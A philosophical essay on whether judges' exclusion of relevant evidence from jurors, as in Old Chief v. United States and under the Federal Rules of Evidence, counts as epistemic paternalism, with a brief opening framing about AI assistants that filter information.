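# Is Keeping Evidence from Jurors Paternalism Toward Them, and Can It Justify Filtering by AI Assistants?

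## What courts keep from jurors, and what paternalism means

Epistemic paternalism is interfering with a person's inquiry, without their consent, to improve their own beliefs, knowledge or understanding. The philosopher Alvin Goldman introduced the idea to epistemology, the theory of knowledge, in a 1991 paper. His leading example was that judges in American trials keep some relevant evidence from jurors, and philosophers have since used it as the standard example of justified epistemic paternalism. Critics answer that judges exclude evidence for the sake of defendants, other litigants and correct verdicts, so the practice is not paternalism toward jurors. Someone who designs an AI assistant to leave out relevant information so that users end up with better beliefs might hope to justify this by comparison with the courts. The comparison would offer much less support if courts do not exclude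 evidence to improve jurors' beliefs for the jurors' own sake.

### Old Chief's earlier conviction

In 1993 officers arrested Johnny Lynn Old Chief after a fracas with at least one gunshot. Federal prosecutors charged him with assault with a dangerous weapon, using a firearm in a crime of violence, and possessing a gun after a felony conviction. To prove the last charge, they had to show that he had such a conviction. He had been convicted of a 1988 assault that caused Rory Dean Fenner serious bodily injury, and sentenced to five years in prison.

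Before trial, Old Chief offered to concede that he had been convicted of a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, so that the judge could tell the jury only that. The prosecutor refused, insisting on his right to prove the case his own way, and the trial judge agreed with him. The jury therefore received the court record, which included the victim's name, the injury and the sentence, and found Old Chief guilty on all counts. An appeals court upheld the verdict, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision by five votes to four in *Old Chief v. U.S.* (1997).

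In *Narrative Relevance, Imagined Juries, and a Supreme Court Inspired Agenda* (2002), the legal scholar Richard Lempert argues that the record added very little that the jury could properly use. He points out that the concession would have given jurors everything the law let them take from the conviction, which was that Old Chief was a felon and would be guilty if he had possessed the gun. The rest of the record could only suggest that he was a violent man, when the trial was about whether he had acted violently. Without the gun-possession charge, the law of evidence would have excluded the conviction altogether.

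The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that the record was relevant, because the name of the offence helped to prove that Old Chief had a disqualifying conviction. But the Court found a risk of "unfair prejudice". In a criminal case, it explained, this means that evidence may "lure the factfinder" into convicting on some improper basis, when only proof that the defendant committed this particular crime should count. (The fact-finder is whoever decides what happened: the jury, or the judge where there is no jury.) One improper basis is to reason from a past bad act that the defendant is the kind of person who probably committed this crime too. To weigh the risk, the Court said, a judge should compare the evidence with the substitutes actually available. If a substitute proves as much with less danger, the judge should discount the value of the original evidence, and exclude it if the danger substantially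 outweighs that discounted value. Old Chief's admission proved the conviction as well as the record did and carried none of the danger, so the trial judge abused the court's discretion by admitting the record.

The holding is narrow, and Justice Souter's opinion is surprisingly respectful of jurors. He preserved the general rule that a defendant cannot keep out the prosecution's evidence by conceding what it would prove, and he based this on how jurors think. They expect a story, and they expect to see a gun when the charge involves one. If a party replaces evidence with a bare announcement, they are apt to notice the gap, wonder what someone is hiding, and hold it against whoever seems responsible. Lempert reads this as portraying jurors as active, curious and intelligent, unlike the fragile lay people of some earlier decisions, whom hearsay or junk science could easily mislead. Yet the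 same Court thought that a few lines about an old assault could lead such jurors to a bad inference. The case for excluding evidence evidently doesn't require jurors to be stupid, only that certain items influence them more than those items are worth as evidence.

### What the rules keep out, and why

The *Federal Rules of Evidence* (House Judiciary Committee, 2025), which govern trials in US federal courts, admit relevant evidence unless the Constitution, a statute or another rule provides otherwise. Evidence is relevant if it has any tendency to make a fact that matters to the case more or less probable, which is a low bar. The exclusions that interest philosophers therefore keep out evidence that bears on the truth.

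Rule 403 gives judges discretion to exclude relevant evidence if certain dangers "substantially" outweigh its probative value, meaning its worth as proof. The dangers include unfair prejudice, confusion of the issues, "misleading the jury", delay, wasted time and needless repetition. The phrase "misleading the jury" is the rule's clearest support for the idea that judges look after jurors' beliefs, but several other items on the list concern running a trial efficiently. The drafters' notes, reprinted in the United States Code's *Article IV. Relevance and Its Limits* (2023), define unfair prejudice as "an undue tendency to suggest decision on an improper basis", commonly but not necessarily an emotional one. The Supreme Court later defined the term in much the same way.

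Rule 404 bars evidence of a person's character or other crimes when it is offered to show that the person acted in character on a particular occasion. Courts may admit evidence of other crimes for another purpose, such as proving motive, a plan or identity. The accused may also offer evidence of their own good trait, and the prosecutor may offer evidence against that trait only after they do. The drafters conceded that the basis for this pattern lay "more in history and experience than in logic", though they thought that differences in the risk of prejudice could fairly justify it. The exception gives the accused a choice that the prosecutor lacks, which looks more like fairness to a person on trial than care for jurors.

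The drafters quoted the California Law Revision Commission on the dangers of character evidence. The commission had warned that such evidence proves little, distracts from what actually happened, and lets the fact-finder reward good people and punish bad ones whatever the evidence shows. This warning combines two different failures. One juror may give an old assault too much weight as evidence of a new charge, and so come to believe falsely that the defendant fired the gun. Another may think the charge unproven but vote to convict anyway, because he thinks a man like that belongs in prison. The second juror need not be wrong about anything that happened, and the fault lies wholly in the verdict. Keeping the old assault out guards against both failures, but it improves a juror's beliefs only in the first case.

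Hearsay, the third large exclusion, is roughly a statement that someone made outside the courtroom and that a party offers as proof of what it asserts. For example, a witness might testify that a neighbour claimed to have seen the defendant running away. The United States Code's *Rule 802. The Rule Against Hearsay* (2011) bars hearsay unless a statute or another rule allows it, and there are many exceptions. The reasoning for the bar starts from perception, memory and narration, which the United States Code's *Article VIII. Hearsay* (2013) lists as factors for judging any testimony. The neighbour may have seen, remembered or described the event badly, and the other side can question her about this in front of the jury only if she testifies.

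A recent change in the law follows the same reasoning. Witnesses sometimes contradict what they said before trial. Under the old rule, jurors could usually use the earlier statement only to doubt the witness, not as proof of the facts, and judges had to tell them so on request. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025), which drafts amendments for the federal courts, argued that the dangers of hearsay are "largely nonexistent" for these statements, because the person who made them is in court and open to cross-examination. It also wanted to eliminate the instruction to jurors, which it found confusing. The U.S. Supreme Court (2026) adopted the amendment in April, effective December 1, 2026. There is less reason to withhold a statement when jurors can see it tested, as one would expect of a rule meant mainly to protect accuracy.

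Other exclusions are more plainly about fairness. Rule 609 allows prosecutors to use some of a defendant's old convictions to attack their truthfulness if they testify. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) found that many courts had admitted convictions that resembled the crime charged or were otherwise inflammatory. In September its supervising body, the Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure (2026), recommended a stricter test. The stated aim was to reduce the risk that the rule deters defendants from exercising their right to testify. That aim is to protect defendants, even if jurors also gain from hearing them. Rule 412, which covers cases of alleged sexual misconduct, protects victims. In civil suits, a judge who considers evidence of a victim's sexual history must weigh the danger of harm to any victim as well as the danger of unfair prejudice to a party.

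Privileges protect relationships. A client's confession to a lawyer may be the best evidence in the case, but the law lets the client keep it from the court so that clients will continue to speak frankly to their lawyers. Privileges between spouses have a similar purpose. Courts exclude evidence from unlawful searches chiefly to deter police misconduct. Neither rule rests on a worry that jurors would misread the evidence. Stolen jewels prove just as much if the police found them in an illegal search. Excluding such evidence makes jurors' beliefs less accurate, and the law accepts that loss in order to protect relationships and deter misconduct.

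So privileges and the rule on unlawful searches don't work as examples of epistemic paternalism. The remaining candidates are the hearsay rule, the ban on character evidence and parts of Rule 403, because their stated purpose is at least partly accuracy. Even these rules don't specify whose accuracy matters. Rule 102, the general statement of purpose, lists "ascertaining the truth and securing a just determination", which is a goal for the whole proceeding. A proceeding can reach the truth only if the fact-finder does, but that doesn't show that anyone wants the fact-finder to have true beliefs for the fact-finder's own good.

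### Goldman's argument

Goldman began his argument about courts with a norm for individuals. A person forming a belief should base it on all the evidence they have. A stronger version adds that they should gather any further evidence they can get with negligible effort or expense. Few epistemologists would dispute the first requirement, and the second sounds sensible.

He then asked what the norm becomes when one person is about to form a belief on some question and a second person controls what evidence the first will receive. The natural extension is that, from a purely epistemic point of view, the second should give the first all the relevant evidence they can supply with negligible effort or expense. If it is good for reasoners to have all the evidence, it seems good for others to give it to them.

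Courts routinely break this norm. The jurors are about to form a belief on a question, such as whether Old Chief had a gun, and the judge controls what they hear. The excluded material is relevant, and supplying it often takes almost no effort, since the lawyer who offers it may be holding it in her hand. Privileges do not threaten the norm, because it applies only "from a purely epistemic point of view". A judge who upholds a privilege sacrifices the jurors' evidence to a different value and can agree that more evidence would have been better epistemically. Goldman needed rules with an epistemic rationale, and he found them among the rules that exclude evidence because it is likely to mislead.

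Pritchard (2013), in *Epistemic paternalism and epistemic value*, quotes Goldman's conclusion. Goldman wrote that the framers of the rules and the judges often wish to protect jurors "in their search for truth", and are sometimes willing to withhold a category of evidence that they expect to mislead. He called this epistemic paternalism. The rules, in his view, protect jurors from their own "folly", much as parents keep dangerous toys or certain facts from a child.

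Excluding evidence can make a juror's belief more accurate if the juror would badly misjudge that evidence. In an invented example, the other evidence in a trial leaves the chance of guilt at 50 percent, and a past conviction is one and a half times as likely to turn up if the defendant is guilty as if he is innocent. A juror who weighs the conviction correctly moves to 60 percent. A juror who treats it as nine times as likely moves to 90 percent, which is 30 points too high. If the judge had excluded the conviction, the second juror would have stayed at 50 percent, only 10 points too low. Exclusion helps here only because the juror's error is large. A juror who treated the conviction as twice as likely would reach about 67 percent, which is closer to the correct 60 than 50 is. Whether excluding a kind of evidence helps therefore depends on how badly people misjudge it. That is an empirical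 question, and Goldman's argument depends on the answer.

It also depends on a standard for calling one state of belief better than another. Goldman's was veritism, the view that having true beliefs and avoiding false ones is the only basic epistemic good. Everything else epistemologists value, such as good reasons or reliable methods, has epistemic value only as a means to it. A veritist therefore judges a practice of withholding evidence by its results, and approves of it on epistemic grounds if it leaves people with more truth and less error.

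Pritchard is broadly sympathetic to Goldman's position but finds the standard too narrow. He explains why with an analogy. Nobody values one of two identical cups of coffee more because a reliable machine made it. If reliability matters only as a means to good coffee, it adds nothing once the coffee is good, and a veritist must likewise treat a true belief from a lucky guess as epistemically no worse than the same belief from sound reasoning. Pritchard replies that this concerns only epistemic value. Knowledge may still be worth more than a lucky guess practically or ethically, and if so, even a veritist who withholds evidence for people's own good has a reason to aim at knowledge and not just true belief. For example, jurors who never learn why a piece of the story is missing may well reach the true verdict but understand the case less well than they otherwise would have.

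### The conditions of paternalism

Whether Goldman was right to call the practice paternalism depends on what the word means. Suber's encyclopedia entry *Paternalism* (1999) defines it in the usual sense, as acting for another person's good without that person's consent, as parents do for children. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, in *Paternalism* (1971), defines it more narrowly, as roughly any interference with a person's liberty of action that is justified "by reasons referring exclusively to" that person's own welfare, good, happiness, needs, interests or values.

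Hardly any actual law would pass Dworkin's test, because of the word "exclusively". Pritchard uses seat-belt laws, the standard example of paternalism, but he has to stipulate that their sole purpose is to protect the person who wears the belt. He admits that this is probably false, since an unbelted passenger in the back can injure the people in front. Philosophers disagree about what to call interference with mixed aims.

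Paternalism is usually defined by three conditions: someone interferes with a person, without that person's consent, and for that person's own good. Each has an epistemic counterpart. The first becomes interference with inquiry, which Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij, in his 2013 defence of epistemic paternalism, describes as constraining someone's ability to access, collect and evaluate information in whatever way they see fit. A friend who reports only the main findings of a long study does not interfere in this sense, because the listener can still read the rest.

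The consent condition carries over almost unchanged. *Silencing, Epistemic Injustice, and Epistemic Paternalism* describes it as not consulting people beforehand, as when a school doesn't ask students for approval before deciding what its lessons will leave out. Finally, the good is epistemic, an improvement in what the person believes, knows or understands. In *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good*, Bullock argues that defenders of epistemic paternalism face a dilemma over why such an improvement is valuable, since they must say either that it contributes to the person's wellbeing or that it has a specifically epistemic value. She uses the term "epistemic paternalism" for the thesis that such interference is justified when it is likely to make the person epistemically better off, while other writers use it for the practice itself. The distinction matters because someone can think that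 judges practise epistemic paternalism and that they should stop.

Keeping evidence from jurors easily meets the consent condition, because nobody asks them which evidence they would like to hear, and they could not give an informed answer without learning what it was. Under Rule 103(d), federal judges must also run a jury trial, as far as practicable, so that nobody suggests inadmissible evidence to the jury by any means. Jurors may therefore never find out that evidence was kept from them.

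Most of the disagreement is about the third condition. Old Chief, whose liberty depended on the ruling, objected that the record of his conviction would make it harder for the jury to hold the government to its burden of proof. No juror had complained, and it is not obvious what any juror stood to gain beyond a better chance of being right about a stranger's guilt. If that counts as the jurors' own good, and judges exclude evidence at least partly to secure it, Goldman's label can be defended. If a juror's true belief matters to the court only because a defendant's freedom depends on it, the label looks wrong, and Goldman himself acknowledged that defendants were the main beneficiaries.

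The first condition is also open to doubt. A driver is already pursuing her own ends when the state tells her to buckle up, whereas a juror's inquiry into Old Chief's conduct began only when a court summoned the juror and set both the question and the materials for answering it. One can interfere with an inquiry only if the inquirer had some freedom to pursue it differently, and it is disputed whether jurors have any such freedom.

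## The case that exclusion protects litigants and so is not paternalism

Goldman admits, as Pritchard reports it, that the epistemic goods of keeping evidence from jurors go mainly to defendants, which sets the case apart from a seat-belt law. Goldman concedes more here than he seems to, because a defendant gains no true belief, knowledge or understanding when the judge keeps an earlier conviction of his from the jury. The defendant already knows whether he committed the crime. He gains a better chance of keeping his liberty unless the prosecution proves its case. So the main beneficiary is the defendant, not the jurors whose evidence the judge controls, and the benefit to him is not epistemic.

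Pritchard still calls excluding evidence paternalism because he thinks it shares enough with standard cases. Yet in his textbook chapter *Law*, he explains the practice by what it does for defendants. He writes that a legal system should protect the rights of innocent people, and so needs safeguards against convicting them. He also writes that the system controls jurors' evidence because it doesn't trust them to evaluate it correctly. The two explanations are compatible, since evidence that jurors may misjudge is a danger to defendants. Distrust alone isn't paternalism. A bank that won't give a new clerk the vault combination distrusts the clerk, but it withholds the combination to protect its depositors.

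### Mill's two principles

The distinction behind this objection long predates the debate about evidence. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use power over a member of a civilised community, against his will, only to prevent harm to others. Dworkin points out that Mill's "one very simple principle" is at least two. The first is that preventing harm to others is sometimes a good enough reason to interfere with someone. The second is that a person's own good never is. Hardly anyone disputes the first, and the argument over paternalism concerns only the second.

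A judge can justify excluding evidence solely by Mill's principle about harm to others. A juror who gives too much weight to an old assault conviction may harm someone else by helping to send an innocent man to prison. Mill could have excluded the record of conviction at Old Chief's trial and still believed that paternalism toward adults is always wrong. If so, the jury example can't show that paternalism is sometimes right.

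Dworkin's early definition gives the same result more quickly. If paternalism is interference justified only by the good of the person interfered with, then a single reason concerning the defendant is enough to make exclusion not paternalistic toward jurors. But a definition this strict also excludes much that Dworkin considered paternalistic. He admitted that pure examples are hard to find, since legislators and judges can usually justify a law in several ways. The Rhode Island Supreme Court, for instance, upheld a law requiring motorcyclists to wear helmets partly because injured riders might need public support. Dworkin thought this reasoning very dubious, and he put helmet laws first in his own list of paternalistic interferences. In his later encyclopedia entry, he still required that the paternalist act "only because" the interference will do the other person good, but he asked whether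 this condition is too strong when concern for third parties also plays a part.

Critics of the jury example would therefore do better to ask how much of a practice would survive if its only reason were to protect the people it restricts than to rest their whole case on the word "exclusively". A helmet law would still serve its main purpose, protecting riders' heads, even if injured riders cost the public nothing. But nobody would have a reason to keep evidence of an old assault from jurors if there were no defendant or other litigant to protect. Someone who reads about the case at home may misjudge that assault as badly as any juror, yet judges don't try to protect his beliefs unless he might end up on the jury.

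Excluding evidence to protect a defendant also doesn't fit Dworkin's category of "impure" paternalism, which restricts some people in order to protect others, as when a government bans the manufacture of cigarettes to protect smokers. He counted this as paternalism, and not as ordinary prevention of harm, because smokers take part in harming themselves and could avoid the harm by not smoking. People who live beside a polluting factory have no such choice, so restricting the factory isn't paternalism. A misjudged defendant is in the position of the factory's neighbours, since he does nothing to bring the misjudgment about, and Old Chief fought it as far as the Supreme Court. Even if the category did fit, the court would be treating the defendant paternalistically, since he is the one it protects, and the jurors would be in the position of the cigarette manufacturers.

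### What the judge would still want

In *What's Epistemic About Epistemic Paternalism?*, the philosopher Elizabeth Jackson offers a test that doesn't depend on the word "exclusively". She distinguishes the reasons that could justify an interference from the reasons that actually motivate someone to interfere. She thinks only the motivating reasons belong in a definition of paternalism, because whether an interference is justified is a separate question. So whether a judge who excludes evidence is an epistemic paternalist depends on what motivates the judge to exclude it.

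It is hard to tell whether a judge is aiming at true beliefs in the jurors or at a just verdict, because true beliefs usually lead to just verdicts and so both aims nearly always lead to the same ruling. Jackson separates them by imagining a case in which false beliefs in the jury would lead to convicting the guilty and freeing the innocent. Jackson thinks the judge would then probably no longer be moved to interfere in the same way. She might have moral reasons not to lie to the jury, but she might well withhold evidence even though this left the jurors with worse beliefs.

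Suppose the jurors in an innocent man's trial make two mistakes. They distrust his best witness because she is nervous, and they misread a laboratory report in his favour. The mistakes cancel out, and the jury will acquit. If someone corrected only their reading of the report, the jurors would have one fewer false belief but would convict. It is hard to imagine a judge who knew all this regretting the acquittal for the jurors' sake.

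In *Does legal epistemology rest on a mistake?* (2021), David Enoch, Fisher and Spectre ask a similar question about whole legal systems. If you were designing the system your own children would live under, how many extra false convictions would you accept so that fact-finders more often *know* what they find, rather than merely get it right? They think the answer is obviously none. They say the same about false acquittals, since a system that acquits more guilty people deters fewer assaults and murders. They extend the point to justification, certainty and any other epistemic status a belief can have apart from being true.

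They allow that accurate findings may matter in their own right, for example when a court sets the record straight about whether someone committed sexual harassment. But a court announces its findings publicly, and their accuracy is separate from the accuracy of a juror's private opinion. A correct finding sets the record straight whatever the jurors believe. The two tests therefore work well together. Enoch and colleagues find no reason to give jurors knowledge if doing so makes verdicts less accurate, and Jackson finds no reason to give them even true beliefs if doing so makes verdicts less just.

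Neither test proves that judges don't care about jurors' beliefs. Enoch and colleagues concede that refusing to give up any of one good for another may show only that the first always takes priority. A surgeon who would never risk a patient's life to relieve his pain may still care a great deal about the pain. Similarly, if two rules served defendants equally well, a judge might prefer the one that leaves jurors better informed. Jackson concludes only that the epistemic motive is not the judge's *primary* motive, so exclusion doesn't meet Dworkin's early definition of paternalism but may still meet others.

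Enoch and colleagues report a remark by the judge Aharon Barak that he looked for complete certainty when judging and would acquit if he were convinced only that guilt was 90 percent likely. They find something admirable in this. To accommodate it, they tentatively suggest that people inside an institution may need to think differently from those who design it. The designers of baseball can consider the crowd's enjoyment, but the umpire should just call the pitches as he sees them. A conscientious juror may likewise refuse to convict unless she knows that the defendant did it, even if the designers of the system attach no value to her knowing. On this account, questions about which evidence to admit are for the designers, so a juror can care very much about her own knowledge without that being the reason anyone keeps evidence from her.

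### Jackson's dilemma

Jackson turns these doubts into a dilemma about what "epistemic paternalism" means. If the term covers only acts done solely for another person's epistemic good, then keeping evidence from jurors is not an example, and neither are most of the other cases Goldman discussed. Schools deny drug dealers equal time in health classes largely to keep pupils off drugs, and regulators forbid deceptive advertisements mostly because people act on them when they buy things. Philosophers would have spent a great deal of effort on a few rare cases of little practical importance, such as a philosophy teacher who steers her students' reading purely so that they will understand an abstract debate.

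If paternalism can instead have mixed motives, excluding evidence can count as paternalism toward jurors, provided judges care at least partly about jurors' beliefs. But Jackson doubts that much would then distinguish epistemic paternalism from the ordinary kind, or that it would need its own justification. On one side of Bullock's dilemma, better beliefs matter because they serve wellbeing, and epistemic paternalism likewise becomes general paternalism.

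Jackson's weakest reason for resisting mixed motives is that counting them would be out of step with the literature, for which she cites Bullock among others. The definition Bullock works from requires only that the interference aim "exclusively or not" at an epistemic improvement, and Bullock lists the jury as a mixed case, though she adds that justice is "perhaps the main reason". Jackson raises a better question when she asks how large a part the epistemic motive must play. It might have to outweigh the others or be strong enough to move the interferer by itself. The jury case would probably fail both standards, because it is hard to believe that a judge would exclude evidence for the sake of jurors' beliefs if no verdict depended on them. It could pass only if any epistemic motive were enough. For the rest of her paper, Jackson assumes that an act with a primarily non-epistemic motive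 isn't epistemic paternalism.

The jury example is weaker than the dilemma suggests, because it can't be defended even as ordinary paternalism. In the health class, a teacher who didn't care whether pupils had true beliefs about drugs might still withhold the dealer's side of the story to protect their health. That would be ordinary paternalism, since the pupils' health is their own good. But a judge who didn't care about jurors' beliefs for the jurors' sake would be left only with concern for defendants, victims and the public, and acting on that concern isn't paternalism toward jurors.

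### A better verdict from a worse belief

The cases so far in which justice and true belief diverge have been contrived. Simple arithmetic shows that they can also diverge in an ordinary trial, where a judge excludes an old conviction because jurors would give it too much weight.

The arithmetic comes from Lempert (1977), in *Modeling Relevance*. It takes the odds of guilt before an item of evidence comes in and multiplies them by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the defendant is guilty than if he is innocent. In Lempert's example, the odds start at 1 to 1. The culprit left type A blood, which the defendant shares with half of the suspect population. The match is certain if he is guilty and has a probability of one half if he is innocent, so the ratio is 2, the odds rise to 2 to 1, and the probability of guilt becomes 0.67. Lempert wanted to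 clarify what the rules of evidence do, not to have jurors do such sums. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* notes that likelihood ratios have since become a common measure of relevance.

In an invented trial, the jury may convict only if the probability of guilt is at least 0.9. The other evidence puts the odds of guilt at 2 to 1. An old conviction, weighed properly, multiplies those odds by 3, to 6 to 1, or a probability of 0.86. Jurors overrate it and multiply by 5, to 10 to 1, or 0.91.

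The full evidence, properly weighed, supports a confidence of 0.86 in the defendant's guilt. That is below the 0.9 needed to convict, so he should go free. If the judge admits his earlier conviction, the jurors reach 0.91 and convict him. If she excludes it, they stay at 0.67 and acquit. Exclusion therefore benefits the defendant by producing the verdict that the full evidence supports. But it makes the jurors' beliefs less accurate, because it leaves their confidence 0.19 too low, whereas admitting the conviction would have left it only 0.05 too high.

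Letting jurors hear about the conviction also comes out better if we measure their distance from the truth, as a veritist may insist, instead of from the "proper figure". Odds of 6 to 1 imply that, of 700 defendants with exactly this evidence against them, 600 are guilty and 100 are innocent. The truth is 1 for each guilty defendant and 0 for each innocent one. Jurors who don't hear about the conviction, at 0.67, are on average 0.38 away from the truth, and jurors who do, at 0.91, are on average 0.21 away. Squaring the distances, so that large misses count for more, gives averages of 0.16 and 0.13, which still favours letting the jurors hear about the conviction.

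If the judges in the same 700 cases admit the old convictions, the juries convict everybody, including 100 innocent people. If the judges exclude them, the juries acquit everybody, including 600 guilty people. Exclusion therefore produces more wrong verdicts, and it is right by the law's standard only because that standard treats convicting an innocent person as far worse than acquitting a guilty one. Lempert showed how to turn that difference into a threshold for conviction. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as regrettable as a wrongful acquittal, a jury should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 0.91, and if it is five times as regrettable, above 0.83. A threshold of 0.9 corresponds to nine times, which makes the 100 wrongful convictions as bad as 900 wrongful acquittals, and so worse than the 600 that exclusion produces. In this example, only concern for innocent defendants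 justifies excluding the conviction, while concern for the accuracy of the jurors' beliefs favors admitting it.

This table shows how the result changes with other numbers. The threshold stays at 0.9, and belief is given as its distance from the proper figure.

| Other evidence alone | With the conviction, properly weighed | With the conviction, as jurors weigh it | Effect of exclusion on the verdict | Effect of exclusion on belief |
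|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 (0.67) | 6 to 1 (0.86) | 10 to 1 (0.91) | Better | Worse |
| 4 to 1 (0.80) | 5 to 1 (0.83) | 16 to 1 (0.94) | Better | Better |
| 1 to 4 (0.20) | 3 to 8 (0.27) | 2 to 1 (0.67) | None | Better |

In the middle row, the conviction proves very little but the jurors give it a lot of weight, so excluding it helps the defendant and also brings the jurors closer to the proper figure. Goldman's defenders can reasonably say that this case is typical, since the rules mostly target evidence that proves little. The top row can't refute them, because it shows only that a better verdict doesn't guarantee a better belief.

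The two accounts of what exclusion is for differ on the bottom row. The case against the defendant is so weak that he will go free either way, but hearing about the conviction would leave the jurors far too suspicious of him. Judges have a strong reason to exclude it if they do so for the sake of jurors' beliefs, but if they exclude evidence only for the sake of verdicts, they have a reason only to the extent that they can't be sure how the jury will vote.

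Lempert's own advice to judges depends on whether jurors' mistakes are likely to change the verdict. He thought judges should worry when jurors would treat a likelihood ratio of 2 as if it were 20, but much less when they would treat 100 as 1,000, though both mistakes are tenfold. He reasoned that evidence as strong as 100 to 1 usually leads to the same conclusion whether jurors weigh it properly or overrate it.

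Lempert also quantified the danger that jurors who weigh an old conviction correctly will still hold it against the defendant, and he preferred to reserve the word "prejudice" for this. Jurors may mind wrongly convicting a bad man less than wrongly convicting a good one. If they think a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal when the defendant seems good, but only five times as bad when he seems evil, the probability of guilt they require to convict drops from 0.91 to 0.83. Suppose jurors in the trial at the top of the table weigh the old conviction perfectly and arrive at 0.86. At that probability, they would acquit a man they thought good but convict one they thought evil. Keeping the conviction from them would make their beliefs about the case less accurate but protect the defendant from an unfair standard. Goldman drew on Lempert's analysis to explain the rationale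 of the rules, but this part of it does not support the idea that the rules protect jurors from error.

### Jurors' true beliefs as a means

Goldman's defenders can reply that a court can reach true verdicts only through its jurors, so a judge who wants the right verdict must want them to believe the truth about the case. She therefore does intend their epistemic good, at least as a means to that verdict.

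The link is looser than this, as the arithmetic already shows. Jurors can properly acquit whenever their confidence in guilt falls short of the threshold, and the verdict is the same whether that confidence is 0.67 or 0.86. They don't have to believe that the defendant is innocent, even if he is. The link is tighter for convictions, where jurors must be highly confident of guilt and the court wants that belief to be true. But the exclusions at issue here, of old convictions and bad character, affect verdicts mainly by preventing convictions.

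Even where the link holds, intending to affect someone as a means is different from acting for that person's sake. Many universities hide students' names from the people who mark their exams. A name can be evidence of an exam's quality, since a student who wrote well all year has probably written well again, but it can also mislead a marker who likes or dislikes the student. The university hides names to make markers' judgments more accurate, but it does this for the students' sake. People don't generally call this paternalism toward markers, and it would not be paternalism even if the university had imposed it on them without asking.

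Enoch and colleagues explain why a mere means adds so little to a reason for acting. A professor may have good reason to make her classes entertaining, because students who enjoy themselves learn more. But if entertainment stopped helping them learn, that reason would disappear, unless she also cared about entertaining students for its own sake. Similarly, if a judge wants jurors to have true beliefs only so that they will reach the right verdict, the value of those beliefs to the jurors adds nothing to her reason for excluding evidence.

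Simpson (2022), in *Norms of Inquiry, Student-Led Learning, and Epistemic Paternalism*, treats the justifiability of the jury case as settled, on the ground that jurors judge the facts less accurately if they have access to hearsay or prior convictions. That is a reason to think that exclusion makes jurors more accurate, but it doesn't show that anyone excludes the evidence *in order to* benefit them, as his own definition of epistemic paternalism requires. His everyday example has the same problem. A teacher who suspects that a student paid someone to write his essay asks a colleague what she makes of the evidence, but doesn't mention how defensive the student became, because she might misinterpret it. Leaving this out may well make the colleague's opinion more accurate, but the teacher is the one who needs a reliable opinion, so that he can treat the student properly.

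Those who call exclusion paternalistic could broaden the definition to cover any attempt to improve someone's beliefs, whatever its further purpose. Keeping evidence from jurors would then count as paternalism, but so would anonymous marking and any employer's rule that helps staff see clearly what they are doing for customers. The word would no longer distinguish the practices that worried Mill, in which someone overrides people's choices for their own good.

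A more promising defence is that jurors want to be right. Simpson reports that Goldman and Ahlstrom-Vij both tie the epistemic benefit of a true belief to the believer's interest in the question, so a true answer to a question you don't care about does you little good. Jurors often care very much about the question a court has put to them, so on this view a true belief about Old Chief's guilt would benefit them. For the defence to work, that benefit would still have to be the judge's reason for excluding the evidence, and not just a welcome effect. And most jurors presumably want to avoid convicting an innocent man or letting a dangerous one go, so their interest in the truth is itself largely a concern for other people.

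## The case that jurors lose no freedom of their own

Even if a judge keeps evidence from jurors for their own good, this may not be paternalism, because it may not interfere with jurors at all. If they were never free to decide a stranger's guilt on whatever material they liked, a judge who controls the material takes no freedom from them. Supporters of this argument can point to the power jurors hold over others, or to the fact that most rules of evidence bind lawyers rather than jurors.

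### Power over someone else

Someone who suspects that her neighbour stole a bicycle can think about it however she likes. She can ask around, trust a hunch or lose interest, and the neighbour has no say in it. But if she sits on the jury that tries him, her opinion can help put him in prison. The state has lent her part of its power solely for deciding his case. If she decided it on a hunch, she couldn't defend herself by saying that how she makes up her mind is her own business.

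On this view, the rules about what jurors may consider are like a rule that stops a tax inspector from using her login to read her ex-husband's file. She may want to know more about him, but nobody would say the rule restricts her freedom of inquiry, because she was given access to the files only for her job. Similarly, a juror hears witnesses and handles exhibits only because a court put them in front of her, and she has no claim to more evidence than her task requires. The comparison is weaker for information that she was free to look up at home before the court summoned her.

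The First Amendment to the US Constitution gives very strong protection to speech meant to influence government. Trials are one way governments make decisions, yet judges routinely forbid lawyers to mention evidence that might win the case. Peters (2004), in *Adjudicative Speech and the First Amendment*, finds it odd that American law treats trials differently from other government decisions. When he wrote, the Supreme Court had never considered a free-speech challenge to a rule of evidence. Peters defends the rules partly because they let all the litigants take part fully and fairly in a decision that will bind them. If he is right, the rules do need a justification, but because they restrict the litigants' freedom rather than the jurors'.

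### Rules for lawyers

A judge who excludes an old conviction under Rule 403 gives an order to the prosecutor. She doesn't order the jurors to do anything.

In *The Best Evidence Principle* (1988), the legal scholar Dale Nance built a general account of evidence law around the duties of the parties. He was responding to decisions such as *United States v. Gonzales-Benitez*, in which defendants objected to testimony about some conversations because tapes of them existed. The appeals court took "best evidence" to mean only the rule that a party must produce the original to prove what a document or recording contains. Nance argued that the court should have asked whether the trial judge could refuse the testimony under the broader principle that a party should present the best evidence reasonably available on a disputed question of fact, though he didn't argue that the defendants should have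 won. His principle generally excused a party from producing evidence that its opponent could easily get.

The principle is needed because lawyers try to win, and the most useful evidence for winning isn't always the most useful for finding out what happened. Suppose a neighbour saw the defendant running away and told a friend about it. The neighbour is surly and has a grudge against the defendant, while the friend is charming. The prosecutor would rather call the friend, but the hearsay rule makes him call the neighbour. On Nance's view, as Dufraimont (2008) explains it in *Evidence Law and the Jury*, such rules override the parties' tactical preferences so that fact-finders get evidence in its most reliable form. Dufraimont gives a similar explanation for the law's preference that ordinary witnesses describe what they observed and leave jurors to draw the conclusions. On this reading, the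 rules reflect distrust of the lawyers who choose the evidence, and respect for jurors as people who deserve better evidence than lawyers would choose to give them.

Dufraimont reports that Nance, in *Naturalized Epistemology and the Critique of Evidence Theory* (2001), observed that evidence rules are paternalistic only to the extent that they aim to control juries. He was replying to Ronald Allen and Brian Leiter, who had suggested that epistemic paternalism is a feature of evidence rules in general. Allen has since moved away from that view. In *Minimal Rationality and The Law of Evidence* (2025), he, Pardo and two colleagues set out to replace the century-old belief that the law makes trials accurate by demanding reliable evidence and treating jurors paternalistically. They argue that the law requires only minimal rationality and relies on the contest between the parties for accuracy.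 Nance, by contrast, thinks that the rules have to correct that contest, but both accounts move attention away from jurors' supposed weaknesses.

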